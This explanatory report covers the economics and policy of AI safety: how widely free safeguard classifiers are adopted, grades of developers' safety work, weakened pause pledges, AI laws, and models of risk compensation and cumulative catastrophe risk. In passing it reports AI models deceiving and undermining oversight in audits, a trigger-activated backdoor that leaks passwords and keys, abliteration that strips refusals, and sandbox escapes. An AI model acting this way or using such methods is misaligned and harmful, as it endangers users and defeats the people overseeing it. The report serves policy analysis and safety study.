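### Free tools and who uses them

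Several companies give away classifiers. Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* describes a 12-billion-parameter classifier that checks text and images and sorts harmful content into 14 categories, including violent crime, weapons of mass destruction and self-harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which apply a written policy, are also free to use and change.

A classifier that is free to download still costs money to run. Llama Guard 4 needs one GPU, which at $3 an hour costs about $26,000 a year to keep on. That would add 26% to the bill of a start-up that spends $100,000 a year answering requests, but only about 0.03% to that of a company that spends $100m.

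Download counts suggest that few people who run an open-weight model add the safeguard made for it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* has 5,595 downloads in a month, while gpt-oss-120b, the ordinary model it is based on, has over 3 million, about 540 times as many. The comparison is rough because it leaves out a smaller version of the safeguard, which is easier to run and probably more popular. Also, one copy of a classifier can check millions of requests, and automated systems may download the ordinary model repeatedly. But the gap is so wide that most people running gpt-oss probably use a different safeguard or none.

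ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, reports that a free classifier for detecting sexual images had 90.5 million downloads a month, the second most of any model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A website that lets people upload pictures has its own reasons to keep pornography out, since it could lose users and advertisers. A company gains much less from checking whether someone is asking about pathogens, because the victims of an attack would mostly be strangers.

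Adoption also depends on convenience. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a conference on open AI, reports that developers struggle to find classifiers with the behaviour, speed and accuracy they need. Some of the classifiers it compares work only in English, and it calls for a standard way of reporting results so that developers can choose between them. The AI Alliance, a group that supports open AI, found that safety had received less attention than the release of new open models.

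*Petri* (2025) describes Anthropic's automated auditing tool of the same name, which drew out deception and attempts to undermine oversight in a test on 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that other companies will trust the results. The two users Anthropic names are itself and a government body, which is weak evidence that competing developers have adopted the tool. However, outsiders can run Petri on any model they can access, so its benefits don't depend entirely on developers' willingness to use it.

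Businesses that use models have a strong reason to look at price first. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* cites a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of the cheaper open-weight models. The bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. If a company's bill falls from $1m to $100,000, it could spend $26,000 on a safeguard and still save 87%, but someone has to decide to buy the safeguard.

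The decision to add safeguards used to belong mostly to the model's developer. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) covers guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that companies running these models may have to supply the controls themselves. One risk is that somebody altered the model before the company downloaded it. Researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery used public data and a rented GPU to hide a *backdoor*, a behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, in an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the trigger appeared, the model output a project's passwords and keys. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a file's cryptographic signature to confirm that the file matches the one the developer published.

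Warnings alone don't stop people from using flawed models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable and found that 5,040 GitHub repositories and 1,239 Hugging Face applications used some of them despite published warnings. Only 3.9% of the flagged models appeared in any of the Hugging Face applications, so many of the others may have few users.

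### What developers publish about their own safety work

The most detailed public comparison of large developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

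| Company | Country of parent company | Overall grade | Published safety framework | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) | Yes | C+ |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | No | F |
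| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | Yes | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | No | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | No | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, but the American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66. Four companies have no safety framework, a document setting out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do about them. All four publish the weights of important models, which makes those models' safeguards easy to remove, and they have disclosed little about how they decide whether a release is safe.

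The Future of Life Institute's grades partly measure openness. The institute can't verify most of what companies say, and a company that does good work in private gets little credit. Some indicators reflect the institute's own priorities, such as whether a company answered its survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe. Whether a company has a framework is much less open to interpretation.

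Cost only partly explains which safeguards developers adopt. No company tested the model the index examined with an *uplift trial*, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without AI help. Such trials need volunteers, experts and sometimes laboratories. But a whistleblower policy costs almost nothing compared with training a model, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one. Designs for cheap classifiers were also public, yet FAR.AI easily broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5, made by the well-funded xAI.

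Documentation for open-weight models shows a similar divide. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten most-downloaded model families that organisations released in 2025. The reports for all five American families mentioned selecting training data for safety, but among the other five, only the report for Alibaba's Qwen3 did. Only gpt-oss came with a test against hostile training. No report mentioned training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or helping people to trace modified copies.

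Some of those omissions are reasonable. Training models to resist tampering has worked badly in experiments, so a developer loses little by leaving it out. O'Brien and colleagues published their data filter only in 2025, too late for some of these models. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may have taken a measure without mentioning it. Leaving out the test against hostile training is harder to justify, because it is cheap to run.

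### Promises that depend on competitors

Companies have started to publish safety frameworks voluntarily. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which cites the *International AI Safety Report*, the number of companies with one more than doubled in 2025. But a framework matters most when following it would put the company at a disadvantage, and the leading companies have retreated from commitments of that kind.

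Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Reviewers for the institute's index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises too. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.

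A company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that keep working. Anthropic still paused some training after dropping its pledge to pause alone, and OpenAI also paused some. But most of these pauses followed incidents, whereas the pledge was meant to make the company stop before an accident, which is harder to justify to investors and staff.

In September Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, whatever others did, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. This promise demands less than the pause pledge. Evaluators need access and some of the staff's time, but letting them in doesn't by itself allow a competitor to overtake the company. The promise should therefore last longer, although it protects the public only if the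 evaluators can publish what they find and the company acts on it. The index's reviewers had complained that almost no company got a truly independent review, and that some developers paid their outside testers.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It also relies on voluntary checks, covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is not legally enforceable, and none of the four companies without a safety framework signed it. An auditor might still help xAI, whose framework the index's reviewers criticised for lacking any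 audit or oversight body.

The Next Web reported a similar gap in an earlier White House arrangement, whose voluntary reviews of hacking risk covered certain closed models but apparently not open-source ones. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an agreement among American companies leaves their developers out. He thinks the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. Such models would give businesses a better choice, but criminals could keep using the others.

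Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a durable replacement. Governments have begun to build one, but its main rules apply to a few large developers.

### What the law requires, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Every provider has to produce some documentation. The costly duties, including evaluations, deliberate attacks on the model and reports of serious incidents, apply only to models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.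 Open-weight developers are excused from some of the paperwork unless their models pose a systemic risk.

These duties usually don't apply to people who modify a published model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat them as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model that cost $100m in computing to train, the threshold would be about $33m. Removing the model's refusals may cost tens of dollars, so these duties don't cover it. Other laws apply if someone then uses the model to commit a crime, but by then the dangerous copy already exists.

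Because the threshold is a fixed number of operations, the law also covers less as training improves. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 a year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 10^24 in 2.1 years. A small developer that reaches it then will be well below the threshold, even though its model is as dangerous as one that was covered earlier. The Commission can lower the threshold or designate a particular model as a systemic risk, but only after it notices the danger.

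The main duties in New York's RAISE Act, which include publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500m that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the Act's starting date as 1 January 2027. A start-up with less revenue can avoid these duties even if its model is as capable as a large company's. There is a case for the exemption, since fixed safety costs are a bigger burden for small firms.

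Illinois has passed SB 315, which requires audits. The Future of Life Institute included it, along with the New York law and California's SB 53, in the legal baseline it gave its reviewers, because many of the nine companies must follow such rules. Compulsory audits would provide the independent check that the reviewers found missing almost everywhere. But they wouldn't give a small developer the money to fix the problems an auditor finds, or stop anyone from altering a model after its release.

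The prospect of these laws seems to have had some effect. The institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached, though these often still lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits. Mistral, which is based in the EU, had no framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. If Mistral publishes one by the next edition of the index, that will be some evidence that the law got it to do what persuasion hadn't.

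In China, regulation also seems to affect which risks companies work on. The index's reviewers thought that the grades for Z.ai and Alibaba reflected China's regulations more than the companies' own initiative. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford University as saying that those regulations focus on political content and social stability rather than catastrophic hacking or biological attacks.

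Stricter rules for open-weight models would meet organised opposition. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit such models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. That is a good argument against a ban, but not against requiring developers to test how well a model resists tampering before they release it.

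### Free certificates and compulsory seat belts

People have responded very differently to cheap protection in two older technologies. Web encryption stops others from reading or changing what passes between a browser and a website. To offer it, a site needs a *certificate*, a file that lets the browser check it has reached the right site. Many site owners used to pay for certificates and install them by hand. At the end of 2015, the non-profit service Let's Encrypt began issuing them free, with software that installs and renews them automatically.

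About 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted at that time. According to the service's 2020 announcement of its billionth certificate, the share was 58% by June 2017 and 81% by February 2020. Between those two dates, the service grew from 46 million to 192 million websites while its annual budget rose from $2.61m to $3.35m, so its cost per website fell from 5.7 cents to 1.7 cents.

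These sites came under pressure to adopt encryption, though no law required most of them to. Google gave encrypted sites a slight advantage in search results from 2014, and in 2018 its Chrome browser began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure". A shop without encryption then risked frightening its customers, and the free certificate made encryption easy to add.

Seat belt use spread much more slowly. The United States required manufacturers to fit belts in new cars from 1968, so drivers could use them at no extra cost. Yet the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put use at about 14% in 1983, the year before New York became the first state to require adults to wear them. Use reached about 42% by 1987, as other states passed similar laws, and now exceeds 90%. Use rose faster in Britain, from about 40% of drivers and front-seat passengers before the law required belts in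 January 1983 to over 90% soon afterwards.

The law wasn't the only reason people started wearing seat belts. New Hampshire still doesn't require adults to wear them, but 70.7% of people there did in 2019, compared with 90.7% nationally. Habits, campaigns and warning chimes can get many people to wear belts, especially once laws elsewhere have made it normal.

AI safeguards that help the company using them resemble web encryption certificates. Filters for sexual images spread because websites wanted them, and a business that lets an AI agent read its email has good reason to want one that ignores hidden instructions. Developers can speed adoption by building the protection into the model or turning it on by default. File signatures could spread the same way if model-sharing sites issued them automatically and put a warning on unsigned models, much as Chrome did with unencrypted pages.

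Companies have less reason to adopt safeguards against misuse than drivers had to wear seat belts. Seat belts were free to use and could save drivers' own lives, yet many drivers didn't wear them until the law required it. A classifier that screens for biological weapons requests mostly protects strangers, costs money to run, and occasionally refuses an honest customer. Voluntary adoption of these classifiers will therefore probably remain patchy. Large developers that fear lawsuits, regulation or damage to their reputations are the most likely to adopt them.

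Legal compulsion is also harder for AI than for cars. Police can see whether a driver is wearing a belt, but nobody can routinely check which model someone runs at home. Websites had to meet the requirements of a few browsers, whereas a person who runs a model privately needs no one's approval. Model-sharing sites are the nearest equivalent to a browser, and they still host models that people have altered to stop them refusing requests. TecnoAndroid's *AI* counts over 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered with *abliteration*, a technique that removes a model's internal mechanism for refusing. Hugging Face has also joined two research organisations, Base Labs and Goodfire AI, in a project to develop and publish better safety methods for open-weight models.

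Classifiers need continual work, so one that is free to adopt may still cost money to keep effective. Seat belts and certificates need less upkeep because attackers don't try to defeat seat belts, and a certificate doesn't need a new design each time someone invents a scam.

Partial adoption also achieves less for misuse safeguards than for web encryption. Encryption on nine out of ten websites protects visitors to those nine, but if nine out of ten equally capable models have excellent safeguards against misuse, a criminal can use the tenth. Partial adoption helps more with safety training that stops models from deceiving their users or breaking out of their sandboxes, because each developer that adopts it makes its own models less likely to cause an accident.

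## Does cheaper safety lower the risk, or does it buy more speed?

Once a safety measure has made sandbox escapes rare, a developer can run its models as before with less danger, but it can also give them more freedom or release the next model after fewer tests. Giving them more freedom or testing less would be *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous. It differs from moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear the harm, as a fully insured driver might.

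### Safer at the same performance, or faster at the same risk

In an August 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied risk compensation in AI with a safety-performance tradeoff model. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version with Trager, explains the model with a curve showing the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A developer that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if no disaster happens, much as an investor can expect a higher return for taking more risk.

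A cheaper safety method lets a developer be safer at the same performance, or perform better at the same risk. Competition favours performance, because a company that uses the whole gain for safety may lose to a rival that uses it for speed. With seat belts and bicycle helmets, risk compensation usually removes only part of the safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation thinks it could remove the whole benefit in a race to build AI.

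Suppose a developer chooses a level of performance *p*, and the chance of disaster is *cp*, where *c* is the danger added by each unit of performance. The developer earns *p* if nothing goes wrong and nothing after a disaster, so its expected payoff is:

payoff = *p*(1 − *cp*)

Raising *p* increases the reward but lowers the chance of collecting it. The developer's best choice is *p* = 1/(2*c*), which makes the chance of disaster *c* × 1/(2*c*), or 50%. Because *c* cancels out, making safety easier doesn't change the risk. If researchers halve *c*, the developer doubles *p*, and the chance of disaster stays at 50%.

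The result changes if the developer can't raise performance any further, perhaps because the next improvement would be impossibly expensive. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit a *performance boundary*. The table shows the example with no limit and with performance capped at 4.

| Danger per unit of performance (*c*) | Best *p* without a limit | Risk without a limit | Best *p* with a limit of 4 | Risk with a limit of 4 |
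|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 0.125 | 4 | 50% | 4 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 50% | 4 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 50% | 4 | 20% |

With the limit on speed, the risk starts to fall only once *c* is below 0.125, because the developer is then at the limit and can't use the gain to go faster. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, since those companies are already going as fast as they can.

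A safety method that stops working on more capable systems has the same effect as a limit. Suppose a new method lowers *c* from 0.125 to 0.05, but only for systems with a performance of 4 or less. The developer still does best at 4, and its risk falls to 20%. Much safety work has this limitation because new models bring problems that old methods don't cover. A method that works equally well at every level of capability would be more useful to a careful developer, but a racing developer could use all of the added safety to go faster.

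### Can cheaper safety make things worse?

In some versions of the model, a safety improvement raises total risk. Modeling Cooperation says this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to decide who wins the competition. It considers both assumptions restrictive and thinks a rise in total risk is very unlikely in practice.

In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that risk rose in a different model, in which two states race to use a powerful technology. Each state learns more over time, and in each period it can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

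In one of their examples, the states are only mildly hostile. If the most powerful version has a chance of disaster just above 20% each time a state uses it, both states hold back from using it. If research lowers that chance to just under 17%, both always use it, and a disaster at some point in the race becomes more likely. Further improvements lower the risk again, because the states have no more dangerous version to switch to. Very hostile states switch to the most powerful version earlier, so safety research is more likely to lower their risk.

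The jumps arise partly because each state has only a few versions to choose from, so a small change in danger can make it switch versions. A company can adjust in smaller steps, for instance by releasing a model to fewer customers, which would probably make any rise in risk smaller. But companies also face some all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to start a large training run.

### What happens when computing gets cheaper

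Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each company's output depends on how much it buys for each purpose:

performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the computing used for performance and safety, *A* and *B* are the company's productivity at each, and *α* and *β* describe how quickly each improves with extra computing. The parameter *θ* describes how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. Safety, *s*, is the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster.

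Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a company buys four times as much computing for both safety and performance. Its performance doubles. If *θ* is 0, *s* also doubles, from 9 to 18, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90% to about 95%. If *θ* is 1, *s* stays the same. If *θ* is 2, *s* halves to 4.5 and the chance falls to about 82%. To stay at 90%, the company would have needed 16 times as much computing for safety instead of four.

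Jensen and colleagues then let companies choose how much to spend, with each company's chance of winning equal to its share of total performance. For identical companies, cheaper computing lowers safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and raises it if *θ* is smaller. They think a strong tradeoff between safety and performance is probably more likely. If they are right, falling chip prices could make AI more dangerous even if no company cuts its safety budget.

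Nobody has measured *θ* for a whole company, and it probably varies between problems. Jensen and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues' finding that helpful and harmless models improved similarly with size, which suggests a low *θ* for that kind of training. Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed training tasks in spring 2026 suggests a higher *θ* for review work.

Competition also creates risk in their model. In a simpler version, two developers compete for one prize under the same rule for winning. Each causes a disaster with probability *cp*, and if either causes one, neither gets anything. Each does best by taking a one-in-three risk, whatever *c* is, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. With three developers, each takes a 40% risk and the chance of at least one disaster is 78%. If they all agreed to hold back equally, each would keep the same chance of winning and the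 danger could be close to zero.

### Who should get a subsidy?

A government might want to subsidize computing for safer companies. In Jensen and colleagues' model, this often backfires because the companies can spend the savings on performance.

A very large discount on safety for one company does lower the risk. If its rivals can no longer compete, it can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety. But this result assumes that the prize has a fixed size. A company that earns more from better AI, even without rivals, would still have a reason to keep improving performance. A single company with such a large advantage would also create dangers that the theoretical model leaves out.

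The effect of a modest discount depends on *θ*. When *θ* is high, giving the discount to the weaker company brings the two closer together, and both neglect safety. Giving it to the stronger one takes some pressure off that company, but at the highest values of *θ* the best policy is no discount. When *θ* is low and each company can cause a disaster, giving the discount to the stronger one is worse, because the weaker one then neglects safety to catch up.

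Giving the discount to the more cautious company isn't reliably good either. Its rival may respond by cutting more corners than the cautious company would have if the rival had received the discount. Jensen and colleagues found that helping the cautious company is better when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. When the companies' views are closer, the same discount can reduce safety. They tested these claims by computer at many parameter values but did not prove them.

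A subsidy tied to safety avoids part of this problem. Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that a discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than a general change in prices. Earlier modelling by The Anh Han and colleagues compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both reduced risk under some conditions, but only the taxes could hold back useful innovation too much.

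### Wouldn't a disaster hurt the developer too?

In the example with *p* and *c*, the developer loses only its reward if a disaster happens. Suppose it also loses another 4 in lawsuits or lost customers. Its best choice is now a risk of (1 − 4*c*)/2, which is always below 50%, so the extra loss makes it more careful. But it takes more risk as safety gets cheaper: 10% when *c* is 0.2, 25% when *c* is 0.125 and 30% when *c* is 0.1. With performance capped at 4, the risk peaks at 33% and falls to 20% when *c* is 0.05. A small safety improvement can therefore increase the risk a fairly careful company takes, even though a large one reduces it.

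A catastrophe that harms everyone may restrain a developer much less than a lawsuit would. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the rival is already hurrying and the winner takes nearly everything. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each company would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe, and whichever system comes first has a 10% chance of causing one. A company that deploys first can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110. If it waits, its rival deploys and it can expect −200, so it deploys, although both companies would be better off if neither did. It faces the expected loss of 200 either way, so making the catastrophe ten times worse wouldn't change its decision.

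Liability that falls only on the company responsible does change the decision. With a penalty of 1,500, deploying first is worth −260, so waiting is better. Tan also suggests sharing the prize, which reduces the loss from coming second. Nobody would be left to collect a penalty after a total catastrophe, but Tan argues that liability for limited disasters would still discourage deployments that could end in a total one, because developers can't know beforehand which kind of failure would occur.

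The cancellation holds only if the rival would deploy anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows in a model of racing laboratories that a company has more reason to wait if racing would add to the danger, though it counts only its own share of the harm. The rival might also slow down if the company holds back.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models that possibility with two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster only while the leading firm is ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits. If the hazard is high enough, the only equilibrium is *pacing*, in which firms that start level with safety advance no faster than it does. If the hazard is low, the only equilibrium is racing. At intermediate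 levels, both equilibria are possible.

When the hazard is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety, the two dividing lines are:

racing only, if hazard < (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*)

pacing only, if hazard > (1 − *g*) × *a*

Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, *a* how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *b* how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. If *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 1.2, the firms pace and the risk is zero. If a safety measure cuts the hazard to 0.4, they race, and the chance of a disaster is 33% within one unit of time and 86% within five.

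Faster safety research has the opposite effect. If *g* rises to 0.9, the dividing lines fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and firms facing a hazard of 0.4 pace again. A firm that keeps level with safety then grows almost as fast as one that races, so firms gain less by racing. Cheaper safety may therefore encourage restraint if it lets developers check more capable systems sooner, but it may encourage racing if it only makes unchecked systems somewhat less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are also less likely to pace if they can hide new models from each other for long, as AI companies can.

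### Customers who want reliability

Customers avoid products that fail, so some safety is part of performance. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In their model, *θ* is then close to zero or negative, and companies that compete harder on performance also become safer. Even then, a company can use a safer system in riskier conditions. A carmaker, for example, might let its system drive on city streets as well as on motorways.

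Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to its model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, since an agency with fewer costly errors can take business from the others. But the developer may spend too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit of its work.

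Tsoy's model covers frequent, minor errors and leaves out catastrophes. A travel agency has little reason to pay more for an AI system that refuses to help with a biological weapon, so buyers' demands should reduce ordinary failures far more than rare disasters. In Tsoy's model, a minimum legal standard can raise safety further, but it lowers profits.

Some methods make a model both safer and better, as human feedback did for InstructGPT. Developers will adopt these without being told to, but wide adoption doesn't prevent risk compensation. If a method halves *c* in the earlier example and also makes every unit of performance worth 20% more, the developer still chooses a 50% risk. The risk falls only if the method makes high performance depend on safety, or if something else limits how far the developer can go.

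These companies don't always behave like the calculating developers in these models. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* finds this way of thinking very useful for a reasonable developer in a hurry, but poor when internal or public politics decides which precautions are possible. It adds that, for the reasonable developer, progress in capability can also increase the safety budget, because a company that gains little from improving its model further gives up less by spending on safety.

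### What developers have done with the gains

Direct evidence of risk compensation would be a case in which a developer made safety cheaper and then chose to go faster because of it. It is easier to find cases where developers did less safety work. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given testers only days to evaluate its models. The Decoder adds that GPT-4 had six months of testing, and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The people involved said testing had become less thorough, so OpenAI seems to have sped up by doing less safety work rather than by doing it more efficiently.

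Leike described OpenAI's release preparation falling from nine months to three, which is closer to a gain used for speed. OpenAI could have used the six months saved for more testing or for earlier releases, and GPT-4's long testing period suggests that at first it didn't use them only for speed. Anthropic's newer classifiers cost far less than the old ones, and testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities in them. Anthropic therefore seems to have used part of that gain to improve safety, although better classifiers may also have made it more willing to release capable models.

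*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence against risk compensation. In the experiment, people chose between safe and unsafe development in a race, and the maximum risk they faced was varied. Their choices depended on how the race was going, not on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. If companies behaved like this, making AI safer would not make them more reckless, so the risk would fall. But they would also not become more careful when the danger grew, and a company that fell behind would still cut corners. The result may not apply to real companies, because the players were not spending billions of dollars or answering to a board.

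Cheaper safety research may free little computing for other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. The figure is rough because it covers one week, staff labelled the work as best they could, and some safety work also improves capability. If safety research became twice as efficient and Anthropic halved that share, it could move 3% of its research computing to capability. If the other 94% already went there, this would increase capability computing by only about 3%.

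Avoiding delays could speed up development much more. A method that let OpenAI show within a day that its models were contained would have saved nearly all of the 25 days that its two general pauses took in 2026.

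## What would each outcome mean for the total risk over decades?

Even a small annual hazard adds up to a large risk if it lasts for decades. The total therefore depends on how fast cheaper safety lowers the hazard compared with how fast cheaper capability raises it. The examples below assume a starting hazard of 2% a year to keep the arithmetic simple, since nobody has measured the real figure.

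### From a yearly hazard to a total

Suppose the hazard stays at 2% a year. The chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 0.98, so the chance of getting through 50 years is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at some point in those 50 years, is about 64%.

This treats each year as a single roll of the dice, but a catastrophe could happen at any moment. If we divide the years into shorter and shorter periods, the result approaches:

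*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

*P* is the cumulative risk and *H* is the total hazard, meaning the hazard added up over the whole period. Here *H* is 2% × 50 = 1, so *P* is 63%. *H* can rise above 1 because it isn't a probability. An *H* of 3 gives a cumulative risk of 95%.

The same formula works when the hazard changes. Suppose cheaper, more widespread capability raises the hazard at a rate *g*, and cheaper, more widespread safety lowers it at a rate *s*. (In the earlier formula for the safety tax, *s* was the factor by which safety gets cheaper each year. Here it measures the effect on the hazard.) If the hazard starts at *h*₀, then after *t* years:

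hazard = *h*₀ × e^((*g* − *s*)*t*)

Adding this up over *T* years gives:

*H* = *h*₀ × (1 − e^(−(*s* − *g*)*T*)) / (*s* − *g*)

If the two rates are equal, *H* is *h*₀ × *T*. The table shows the cumulative risk for a starting hazard of 2% a year.

| Safety's lead over capability (*s* − *g*) | Over 20 years | Over 50 years | For all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 16% | 18% | 18% |
| 0.02 a year | 28% | 47% | 63% |
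| None | 33% | 63% | Certain |
| −0.1 a year | 72% | Almost certain | Certain |

If safety leads by 0.1, the hazard halves about every seven years. The total hazard never exceeds 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, so the cumulative risk stays below about 18%. If safety lags by 0.1, the hazard doubles about every seven years and reaches almost 15% a year after 20 years.

If the rates are equal, the hazard stays at 2% and the total grows by 0.02 every year without limit. The total stays finite only if *s* is greater than *g*, meaning safety improves faster than capability spreads.

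Over a few decades, the starting hazard matters as much as the rates. Gan cites a group of forecasters who in 2022 put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is a hazard of about 0.37% a year. If safety only kept pace with capability, the risk over 50 years would be 17%, about the same as starting with a hazard of 2% a year and a lead of 0.1.

Safety measures may also be unable to remove some of the hazard, which would put a floor under it. For example, nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model. If the floor is 0.1% a year, it adds 0.1 to the total hazard every century, which by itself makes a catastrophe about 10% likely. Adding the 0.2 from the case where safety is ahead by 0.1 brings the risk over a century to 26%. The floor adds only about two percentage points in the first 20 years, so it matters mainly to people who care about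 the distant future.

Uncertainty about the rates raises the expected risk. If safety is equally likely to be 0.1 ahead or 0.1 behind, the expected risk over 20 years is the average of 16% and 72%, which is 44%. Assuming the rates are equal gives 33%.

### What constant rates leave out

Nobody can infer *g* and *s* from the prices of models and classifiers. The lowest price of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, but the hazard surely doesn't rise that fast. If a sevenfold fall in price raises the hazard by a tenth, *g* is only about 0.1. The hazard could also rise even if the prices of capability and safety fell equally fast. If ten developers each add 0.2% a year to the hazard, the total is 2%. If capability then becomes cheap enough for a hundred developers, and each can still afford the same precautions, the total becomes 20%. Each developer would have to become ten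 times safer to bring it back to 2%.

Cheaper safety also lowers the hazard only if developers adopt it. Suppose *g* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.2, but the developers responsible for a tenth of the starting hazard never take the precautions. The hazard from them starts at 0.2% a year and grows at a rate of 0.1, while the hazard from everyone else shrinks. After 11 years, they are more dangerous than all the other developers combined. Over 30 years the cumulative risk is 42%, compared with 17% if everyone takes the precautions.

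Even this is too optimistic about misuse, since criminals can switch to an unprotected model. One such model may be enough for the misuse hazard to keep rising at *g*, unless outside defences improve.

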